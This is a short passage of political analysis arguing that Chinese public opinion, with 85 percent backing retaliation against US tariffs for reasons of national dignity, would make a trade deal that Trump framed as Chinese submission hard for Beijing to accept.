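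Even so, Beijing would find some agreements hard to defend. In the same survey, 85 percent of respondents supported retaliation against American tariffs, and their most common reason was national dignity. An agreement that Trump presented to Republicans as China's submission to American rules would offend that sense of dignity. Xi could censor some of Trump's boasts, but the Chinese officials deciding whether to sign would still hear them.
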